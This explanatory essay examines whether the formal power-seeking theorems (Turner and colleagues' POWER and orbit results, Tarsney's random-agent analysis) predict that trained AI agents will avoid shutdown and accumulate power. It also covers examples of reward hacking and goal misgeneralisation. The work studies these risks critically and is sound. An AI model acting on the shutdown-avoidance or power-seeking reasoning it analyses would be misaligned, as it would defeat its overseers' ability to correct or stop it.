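# Whether "most reward functions" arguments say anything about capable agents trained by gradient methods

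## Reward functions, optimal policies and trained agents

In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent, a system that chooses actions, by scoring what it does with a rule called a reward function. Theorems show that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. Some AI safety researchers take these theorems as a reason to expect that capable AI agents will resist human control. Others think the theorems have no bearing on the agents that companies build, because people choose the rewards and training does not produce an optimal agent.

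Suppose an agent makes a single choice. It can enter a shutdown state or one of three other final states, A, B and C, and it stays in whichever state it enters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, giving 24 reward functions. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so shutting down is optimal under those six and entering another state is optimal under the other 18. With 99 alternatives instead of three, shutdown would be optimal in one case out of a hundred. The agent needs no survival instinct for this result, which arises because the count compares shutdown with all the other final states combined. State A alone is also optimal in only six of the 24 cases.

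Suppose a company trains an agent that will later face this choice. Can we infer from the figure of 18 in 24 what the agent will do?

### States, rewards and policies

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published version 2021), which starts with an MDP that has no rewards. This makes it possible to hold the environment fixed and study how the best behaviour changes as the reward function varies.

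A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and the usual method is discounting: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is then worth

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and the value of a policy is the average of this sum over the runs it may produce. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, from any state. Every reward function has at least one.

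The discount factor γ can determine which policy is optimal. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 per step and state A gives 2 per step, but the agent must spend one step in an unrewarded corridor to reach A. Going to A is then better only if γ is above one half. Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown concerns the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, so the step in the corridor makes no difference.

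The environment, the reward function and γ determine which policies are optimal, and the definition does not involve a learning process. A trained policy is the rule for choosing actions that a neural network implements after training, and it may be very good without being optimal. Turner and colleagues caution that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the state. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but their proofs cover optimal policies in finite MDPs.

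In the theorems, the reward function defines which behaviour counts as best, whereas in training it supplies a signal for updating the network. The trained agent's learned objective, meaning whatever its behaviour is directed at, may differ from that signal.

### How developers train agents in 2026

The most capable agents of 2026 are large language models with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers first pretrain a neural network by adjusting it to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prompts and preference data from the later reinforcement learning.

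The network's parameters are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a gradient step, software takes a batch of text and calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the probability the network gives to the tokens that actually came next. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that raises that probability. Because the network uses the same parameters for every input, a step on one text also slightly changes how it handles other texts.

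In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and gradient steps make high-scoring attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes one version. The engineers train a separate expert model for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert first learns from high-quality examples, then goes through reinforcement learning with reward models that grade its output against success criteria for that domain. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model make several attempts at a task, then raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Finally, the engineers train one model to match the experts' output probabilities,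 so the training signal in this last stage is agreement with other networks rather than reward.

People choose what this training is for. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", the company's description of how the model should behave. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes using reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer.

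The starting network matters as well as the reward. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another language model, compares reinforcement learning on two base models, one pretrained with examples of tool use and one without. The first trained more stably and reached a higher level.

Gradient training makes small changes to an existing policy, based on the attempts that policy happened to make. This is unlike drawing one of 24 reward functions at random and solving for the best choice. If the agent never refuses to shut down during training, refusing never receives a reward, and whatever the agent later does when someone tries to switch it off is a by-product of training on other things.

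### The thesis behind the theorems

The theorems grew out of an older, informal argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that the robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so any action that allows this has very low value by the robot's own standard, and the robot will act to prevent it. By the same reasoning, he argued that AI systems will seek resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. He applied the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms.

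His argument depends heavily on his definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The argument doesn't apply to a chess program that picks the strongest move in the current position and has no aim regarding future games, however well it plays.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name "instrumental convergence" and worded it more carefully. He argued that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He added that the reason for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future, and that a software agent able to copy itself may have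 little reason to protect any one copy. He also noted that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or that faces rivals of similar strength.

Bostrom offered the instrumental convergence thesis as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers can reliably give it the goal they intend, a forecaster can reason from that goal. If it is a digital copy of a human mind, the forecaster can reason from human motives. If nobody knows its final goals in detail, the forecaster can still make some predictions from instrumental reasons shared by many possible goals. The thesis is therefore less useful the more a forecaster knows about an agent's goals. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make the related argument that it matters whether power helps with the goals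 future systems actually have, and that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably narrow those goals down.

Bostrom's wording also combines two claims, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates. Goal Realization is the claim that power would make an agent's goals more likely to be achieved, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents will seek power. Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization without a further argument.

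Turner and colleagues tried to make the thesis precise. They model a highly intelligent agent as an optimal policy and power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they replace the loose phrase "a wide range of final goals" with a count over reward functions.

### From a theorem to a forecast

Getting from a theorem about optimal policies to a forecast about a trained agent takes four steps, each of which needs a premise that the theorem does not supply.

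1. From a proportion of reward functions to a probability that developers specify such a reward. In the small case, 18 in 24 is a probability of three quarters only if all 24 orders are equally likely, and a developer who wants an agent that shuts down has reason to pick one of the other six. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement of rewards equal weight, while designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may be hard to find one without incentives to bad power-seeking. Designers do sometimes miss: in a case that Bales and colleagues recount, a boat-racing system received rewards for in-game points and steered in circles to collect them instead of winning the race.

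2. From the specified reward to a learned objective. Here training can go astray even if the reward is right. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It picked up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them in places where there were no monsters. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit in new situations of an objective that matched the intended one only in training. An agent might also acquire no stable objective at all. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) accordingly lists it as an assumption that the agent learns a goal.

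3. From the learned objective to behaviour in new situations. Suppose the agent has an objective that state A would serve. It will avoid shutdown on that account only if it recognises what shutdown would cost and lets that consideration settle the choice. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out, agents have multiple goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of the rest. An agent directed both at finishing a report and at obeying its operator may stop when the operator asks.

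4. From that behaviour to a harmful degree of power-seeking. An agent that delays shutdown for a minute to save a file has avoided shutdown without taking control of anything. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek power in their sense disempower other agents. For a catastrophe, the agent would have to accept the disempowerment of humanity as a price worth paying. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a further difficulty: without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. He considers the prediction firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

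If any of these steps fails, the theorems do not support the inference to trained agents. That does not show that trained agents are safe, because they might come to seek power for other reasons. Ngo and colleagues' *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for example, makes the familiar claim that many goals give reason to seek power, and adds that training would reinforce the goals that do. Counting reward functions cannot establish the second claim, because it is about the effects of training.

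Researchers have drawn three main conclusions about the theorems. The first is that someone who knows little about an agent's objectives should treat them as roughly a random draw, and so expect the agent to seek power unless developers prevent it. The second is that the results extend to trained agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing a decision procedure's parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and Krakovna and Kramar apply the reasoning to objectives that fit an agent's training. The third, held by critics of the first two, is that the theorems have no bearing on trained agents, because counting reward functions does not show what gradient steps do to a network. Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, as *The Veto Variable*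 (2026) notes.

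## What the 2021 power-seeking theorems prove

People who disagree about trained agents are arguing about the same mathematics, which Turner and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Most later power-seeking theorems build on their framework, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls the "Orbital Markov Model".

The theorems compare two choices in a fixed environment, such as going left or going right. Suppose everything the agent could do after going left has an exact counterpart among the things it could do after going right. Then, roughly, at least as many reward functions favour going right as going left. How much the result tells us depends on what "exact counterpart" and "as many" mean.

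### What an agent can do from a state

Turner and colleagues use a small environment as their running example. An agent stands at a fork with three actions. It can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave. It can go left through a corridor to a pair of states, L1 and L2. It can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1 on the next step. Or it can go right through another corridor to R1 and R2, where it can stay at either state or move between them.

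To describe these options without fixing a reward function, the paper records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its state visit distribution is

f = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for state s and a 0 everywhere else. In a random environment, f is the average over the possible runs. With γ = ½, an agent that starts at L1 and stays there makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to L1. An agent that alternates between L1 and L2 makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2.

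A policy's value is the sum of its visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore determines the value attainable from it under any reward function. L1 has two such distributions (stay, or alternate), R1 has three (stay, alternate, or move to R2 and stay there), and the shutdown state has one.

Some of these options are "dominated", meaning they can never be strictly best, so the theorems can exclude them. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated, because an agent that prefers one to the other does better by staying at its favourite. But an agent can only keep collecting the reward at L2 by alternating between L1 and L2, so that option is not dominated.

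Relabelling the states by swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns staying at L1 into staying at R1, and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. Both are possible from R1, and so is moving to R2 and staying there, which has no counterpart on the left. The options at R1 therefore "contain a copy of" the options at L1. In general, a set X of visit distributions contains a copy of a set Y if some relabelling that swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged turns every member of Y into a member of X. The match must be exact, including the timing and probability of each visit, so having more options isn't enough.

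### POWER

The paper measures power by how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. The definition is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the highest value attainable from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and has no control over that reward. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

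Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state receives the same reward at every step, and the average draw is ½, so its POWER is ½. From R1, the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages ⅔, so R1's POWER is ⅔. L1's POWER is between these, at (⅔ + ½γ)/(1 + γ). This is 0.61 for γ = ½ and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can be at L2 only every other step. If an agent can move in one step to any of 100 states and stay there, its POWER is 100/101, or about 0.99.

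An action seeks POWER compared with another action if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition sets no minimum amount, so entering a room with two places to sit rather than a room with one counts as seeking POWER.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for whatever reward function it has. Turner and colleagues note that, oddly, this gives a person choosing a lottery ticket the power to win, since some choice of ticket wins. In an appendix, they replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows of. In their example, five final states are reachable, but an astronomically large number of useless actions hide two of them. With uniform rewards, the modified measure is ½ for an agent acting at random, ¾ for one that knows how to reach three of the states, and ⅚ for one that can reach all five. The agent that knows how to reach three has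 more usable options on the side of the environment where POWER is lower.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER in the environment. To avoid relying on one distribution, the paper counts reward functions within orbits. An orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging which states get which rewards in one reward function. The 24 reward functions in the opening example, which assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four final states, form one orbit. A reward function that gives 1 to a single final state and 0 to the other three has an orbit of four members, and one that gives every state the same reward has an orbit of one.

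In the theorems, X is favoured over Y for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour X as strictly favour Y. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it and ties aren't counted. For example, the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four final states in four ways, which form one orbit. In three of them, shutdown gets a 1 and ties with other states for optimal, so they aren't counted. In the fourth, shutdown gets the 0 and the alternatives are strictly better. Since only the fourth is counted, this orbit favours the alternatives, although shutdown is optimal in three of its four members.

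If X also has a non-dominated option that its copy of Y lacks, the paper shows that the reverse claim fails, so more members favour X than Y in at least one orbit. This doesn't show that a majority favours X in every orbit.

The definitions also apply to probability distributions over reward functions, where a rearrangement changes which state's reward follows which distribution. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member. A claim about most members of the orbit is then a claim about that one distribution, which makes it an ordinary statement about probability.

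### The swap behind the proofs

Suppose a reward function R makes going left at the fork strictly better than going right, and let v be the most the agent can earn on the left. Swapping the two corridors' rewards, L1's with R1's, and L2's with R2's gives a new reward function, R′.

1. Under R′, an agent that goes right can follow the counterpart of the best left-hand path. It meets the same rewards at the same times, so going right earns at least v.
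2. Under R′, each path on the left earns what its counterpart on the right earned under R. Every one of those earned less than v. So R′ makes going right strictly better.
3. R′ is a rearrangement of R and belongs to the same orbit. Swapping twice restores the original, so two different reward functions never share a partner.

Every reward function in the orbit that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so those favouring left cannot outnumber those favouring right. The swap doesn't change the reward for shutdown, so the value of the third action stays the same. Some reward functions that favour right are not the partner of any that favours left. For example, the swap does not change a reward function that gives 1 at both L2 and R2 and 0 elsewhere, and this function favours right because the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2.

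Proposition 6.6 applies this reasoning to POWER. If one state's options contain a copy of another's non-dominated options, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions. Proposition 6.9 applies the same reasoning to two actions at a fork. The action with the larger set of options tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER.

Designers may be less likely to write down the partner than the original. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues say we might expect that "some orbit elements are more empirically likely to be specified" than others. They also point out that the results apply to a single known reward function, but this is true only in the sense that such a function has an orbit too. Someone who knows the reward function would learn what is optimal by solving for it, and what is optimal for its rearrangements wouldn't change the answer.

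### Final destinations and shutdown

Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the choice between going right and shutting down in the running example. An agent that shuts down reaches its permanent state in one step, but an agent that goes right must first pass through a corridor, so no path on the right exactly matches the shutdown path. This difference matters if the agent is impatient. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, the shutdown state and the two corridors are equally likely to have the highest reward.

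Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by considering only the long-run average reward per step. It compares recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. From the fork there are six: shutdown, staying at L1, R1 or R2, and alternating on either side. Suppose a set D of these distributions contains a copy of a set D′, and the distributions in both sets share no states with the remaining non-dominated ones. Then, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′.

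The theorems cover many regular environments. If one door leads to a single room and another leads to two rooms of the same design, every long-run pattern of behaviour in the single room has a counterpart behind the other door. If the agent can't return through either door, the door to two rooms is the better choice under most reward functions.

In Corollary 6.14, D′ is a single state in which the agent can stay, and D is everything else. The corollary requires only that the agent can also reach, and stay in, at least one other state. For most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward then tend not to end up in the first state. A robot following such a policy may still cross the middle of a room, but it tends not to stand there forever. A shutdown state has no exit, however, so an agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. This is the formal basis for the claim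 that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

The claim depends on the designer modeling shutdown as permanent. If operators can switch the agent back on, the corollary implies only that the agent tends not to stay off forever.

If an agent makes a single choice between shutdown and k other final states, and the rewards of all these states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is best with probability 1/(k + 1). This is 25% for k = 3 and 1% for k = 99, as in the opening example. The shape of the shared distribution doesn't affect these probabilities.

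If the rewards don't all share one distribution, the result can reverse. Suppose the reward for shutdown is uniform between 0 and 2, while the rewards for the k other states remain uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time the shutdown reward exceeds 1 and beats all the others, so shutdown is best with probability 62.5% for k = 3 and 50.5% for k = 99. Corollary 6.14 still holds, because it describes the orbit as a whole. For k = 3, the orbit contains four such distributions, one for each state that could have the wider range, and under the other three shutdown is best only 12.5% of the time. Someone who knows that shutdown has the wider range would therefore get the wrong answer by relying on the corollary.

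The general theorems guarantee only that at least as many of the counted reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. They don't give a proportion like 1/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues suspect that power-seeking incentives are stronger in more complex environments, but they leave open whether a million different swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one swap.

### Pac-Man

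The paper's most familiar example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The environment has the game's rules but not its usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final position of everything on the board, and stays there. In the example, the player is in a position where going left means immediate death. Going left therefore leaves only one long-run pattern reachable, the one where the game ends at once, while going elsewhere keeps thousands reachable. By Corollary 6.14, going elsewhere gives a higher average reward over time under most reward functions.

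Most of the reward functions in this count have nothing to do with playing Pac-Man well. One might give reward only for a particular board configuration. The paper acknowledges that most reward functions don't resemble the original score. The theorem requires this variety because it includes every rearrangement of a reward function.

The conclusion also covers only immediate death. A game-over state records the final position, so being caught later and elsewhere leads to a different state, which counts among the alternatives. An agent that avoids the ghost on the left may well be heading for a death that earns it more reward. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about the 2019 version of the theorems, similarly claims only that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and postpone the end of a game of tic-tac-toe in the limit of extreme patience, where the distribution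 of final states determines what they do.

### Where the theorems apply

All the results concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Beyond that, their conditions differ.

| Result | What it compares | Main conditions | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | Options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at the other | Any γ from 0 to 1 |
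| Proposition 6.9, on POWER | Two actions at a fork | Options after one action contain a copy of those after the other; the agent can't return to the fork after the action with the smaller set | Any γ from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9, on optimality | Two actions at a fork | Same copy condition; the agent can reach the states beyond these actions only by taking one of them | Any γ from 0 to 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | Two sets of long-run patterns | One contains a copy of the other; neither shares states with the remaining non-dominated patterns | Average reward |
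| Corollary 6.14 | One state where the agent can stay, against all other long-run patterns | The agent can also reach and stay in another state | Average reward |

The results with the least demanding conditions hold only for average reward. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves to future work how its results about average-reward optimality relate to what tends to be optimal when γ is slightly below 1.

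In forum discussions, some readers objected that the theorems generally don't apply to random environments, may not apply to environments with cycles, and don't apply where the agent can take a reversible action. They also complained that readers must work through about 20 definitions to find this out. The conditions in the table partly support the objections about where the theorems apply.

The definitions cover random environments, but a copy has to match every probability. Suppose going left leads to one of two final states, each with a 50% chance, while going right offers a choice among ten pairs of final states, all at 51% and 49%. No relabelling turns 50% into 51%, so the theorems don't apply, even though going right offers more choice. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make the requirement hard to meet, and mention "almost similar" sets as a subject for later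 work.

The theorems can also apply to environments with cycles, since the running example has one on each side. The conditions fail when only the smaller set has a cycle of a certain length. Suppose going left leads to a loop through three states and going right leads to 100 states where the agent can stay. The larger set then contains no copy of the smaller one, because no way of staying put matches a loop. Yet if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the loop's average reward exceeds the highest reward among the 100 states in fewer than one case in ten thousand. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an environment that fails them may still have a strong tendency in the same direction.

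The objection about reversible actions is the most serious for everyday choices. If the agent can undo the action with the smaller set and return to the fork, the part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER does not apply. The part about optimality usually fails too, because undoing the action lets the agent reach the states behind every other action at the fork. That part can still hold if the fork has only two actions, so the objection is a little too broad.

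Another result in the paper helps explain why the theory fits reversible steps poorly. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, so a patient agent gains or loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can reverse. The theory is most informative about choices that permanently remove options, most clearly permanent shutdown. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 don't require irreversible actions, but they describe where the agent ends up, not what it does along the way.

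The count also depends on what we treat as a separate state. Suppose an agent first decides whether to shut down and then presses one of three buttons, which lead to A, B and C if it is still running and do nothing if it has shut down. There are four final states, so shutdown is best with probability one quarter under independent, identically distributed rewards. If a log records which button the agent chose, even after shutdown, then shutdown splits into three of six final states, and the probability rises to one half. With a complete log of this kind, most reward functions over the enlarged set of states no longer favor avoiding shutdown. One reply is that no ordinary device could keep such a log, since a camera can't record the choices of an agent that no longer affects anything. Critics answered that a deterministic world with reversible dynamics might preserve the information anyway.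 In either case, the environment alone doesn't determine the result, because someone has to decide which differences a reward function may depend on.

### Pairwise results and detours

Each theorem compares two things at a time. In the running example, L1 has at least as much POWER as the shutdown state for most distributions, and R1 has at least as much as L1 for most distributions. As the paper notes, it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order, because the two comparisons may hold for different members of an orbit. If each held for 60% of an orbit, both could hold for as little as 20% of it.

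The definition of an optimal policy also doesn't imply a tendency to seek POWER. The paper includes a counterexample, and *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* illustrates that kind of environment with a student choosing between college and trade school. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third and leaves the option of going to college afterwards, so it gives access to all three. Trade school therefore has more POWER (¾, the average of the best of three uniform draws) than college (⅔, the average of the best of two). But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the best career is one of the college careers two times out of three, and the student should then go straight to college. In the paper's version, the action with more POWER is optimal with probability ⅓ and the other with probability ⅔.

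The two measures can rank options differently because POWER averages how much the agent can earn, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which option earns more. Trade school, for example, is useful on the way to any career, but for most rewards it is a detour. The post withdrew an earlier interpretation of the 2019 results after Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a flaw in it. Because the two measures can differ, no general theorem can show that agents seek out the states with the most power wherever they start. The 2021 paper instead states conditions under which the larger set of options both gives more POWER and tends to be optimal.

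### What the authors concluded

Turner and colleagues claim more in their discussion than they prove. They write that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. Corollary 6.14 supports this for most reward functions, if the environment represents deactivation as a permanent state and the agent can avoid it. They also conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. No theorem in the paper shows this. The model represents other agents only as part of the environment and has no separate notion of a resource.

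"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and it makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. It says that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking where the theorems' conditions hold. But it adds that we do have prior information, since "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". The orbit count doesn't measure how often designers succeed.

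## The view that random goals make power-seeking the default expectation

People who expect power-seeking by default treat designers' efforts to specify a good reward as weak evidence of what an agent will want. They argue that if designers can't tell which objective an agent has acquired, knowing which one they intended helps little, so a forecaster should start from what agents with most possible objectives would do. On this view, anyone who expects a particular agent to behave differently has to show that training has removed the tendency to seek power.

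### The argument in premises

Tarsney sets out the steps from instrumental convergence to catastrophic risk roughly as follows.

1. Agents with most possible final goals tend to pursue power, provided they are instrumentally rational, meaning that they choose good means to their ends.
2. Intelligence places no particular limits on final goals. An agent that reasons very well about means need not care about human welfare or dislike power. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
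3. It is hard to give an agent the values its developers want, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before the agent acts in the real world.
4. So, before deployment, developers shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent will not pursue power.
5. An agent with superhuman abilities that pursued power would put humanity at risk of catastrophe. It might leave people powerless, use its power for a final goal that is ruinous for them, or harm them along the way.

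The third premise explains why the burden of proof falls on the optimist. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 75% probability that an agent would avoid shutdown if it could, the 18 in 24 from the opening example. Developers test the agent, and it shuts down when asked. If nine in ten shutdown-avoiding agents would comply during the test, perhaps because refusing would gain them nothing, the forecaster's probability falls only to 73%. If only one in ten would comply, the probability falls to 23%. The starting figure therefore matters most when developers lack good tests.

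The argument can also justify concern without showing that power-seeking is very likely. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of it in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

He defends only the first premise and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. He thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard, and cites work arguing that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so a training method could still produce some of them far more often than others.

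### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney wanted a result that assumes less about goals and environments than the earlier theorems, in which agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He uses decision trees, where the agent picks a branch at each choice node and the branches at each chance node have fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes, and the agent's utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1.

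A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node, so it produces a lottery, a list of the final outcomes' probabilities. The agent can also mix lotteries by randomising between strategies. It ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, and judges each position in the tree by the best lottery available from there.

To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

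- Symmetry: exchanging utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable a utility function is.
- Regularity: every region of possible utility functions with more than zero volume has more than zero probability, so the forecaster rules nothing out in advance.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such a system would in effect have no goals.

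Symmetry is the assumption that the rearrangements in each of Turner and colleagues' orbits are equally probable, and whether ignorance justifies it is disputed. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution, so the utilities of different outcomes need not, for example, be independent or uniformly distributed.

He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two ranked positions, is at least as likely to pick the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

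### Four definitions of power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. One range can be wider than another in several senses, which support different degrees of convergence.

| Definition of more power | What the more powerful position offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
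| Interiority | Every lottery that the other position offers, and every slight variation on each | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

The proof for inclusion starts from the fact that an agent in the more powerful position can do everything it could have done in the other, so it never does worse. For each additional lottery, some utility function values it above everything the other position offers. Slightly different utility functions do too, and by regularity this group has a positive probability. Some random agents therefore strictly prefer the more powerful position, none strictly prefers the other, and the rest choose at random.

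Interiority gives a stronger result because the agent can always improve on the best lottery in the weaker position by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This fails only for an agent that values all outcomes equally, and such agents have probability zero.

Relabelling outcomes, as the 2021 theorems do, makes it possible to compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but agents may then be no more likely to choose the position with more options. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels X and Y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet agents go up if they prefer X to Y and down if they prefer Y to X, and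 symmetry makes the two preferences equally likely.

Tarsney uses these results to support some of the familiar claims about survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If the agent could get that lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information can't remove any lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power by interiority if they make it better at achieving any end it might have, though he admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

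The results also apply when an agent must choose between staying in a weak position and gambling on a stronger one, with some chance of a bad outcome instead. If the stronger position is better by interiority, every agent with any preferences at all will gamble once the risk is small enough. If it is better only by inclusion, some agents will gamble and others won't accept any risk.

But real options rarely meet these definitions, as Tarsney concedes, because most actions close off something that another action leaves open. An agent that spends a year acquiring money can't spend that year on anything else.

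### A choice that power does not settle

A tree with three outcomes shows what happens when neither option includes the other. It is the smallest case of the one in Tarsney's proof. The agent chooses between two positions:

- In the veto position, it can rule out one outcome. Each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2.
- In the boost position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5. Each of the other two then has a probability of 1/5.

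We can rescale any agent's utilities so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, since this doesn't affect its choices. Let m be the value of the middle outcome. An agent with a veto rules out its worst outcome and gets an expected utility of (1 + m)/2. An agent with a boost raises the probability of its best outcome and gets 3/5 + m/5. The veto is better if m is above 1/3, and the boost is better if m is below that.

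Tarsney's three conditions don't determine how likely m is to be above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then m is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so a random agent chooses the veto with a probability of 2/3. If each utility is instead the tenth power of such a draw, most outcomes are nearly worthless. This distribution is also symmetric, regular and non-uniform, but the probability of choosing the veto falls to about 18%. Other distributions that meet the conditions can bring that probability as close as we like to 0 or 1.

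So no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent, because whichever of the two positions it puts first, some permitted distribution makes random agents more likely to choose the other. One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability an agent can give to an event, averaged over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes. By this measure the veto position scores 0.69 and the boost position 0.65, although agents with the tenth-power utilities choose the boost about 82% of the time.

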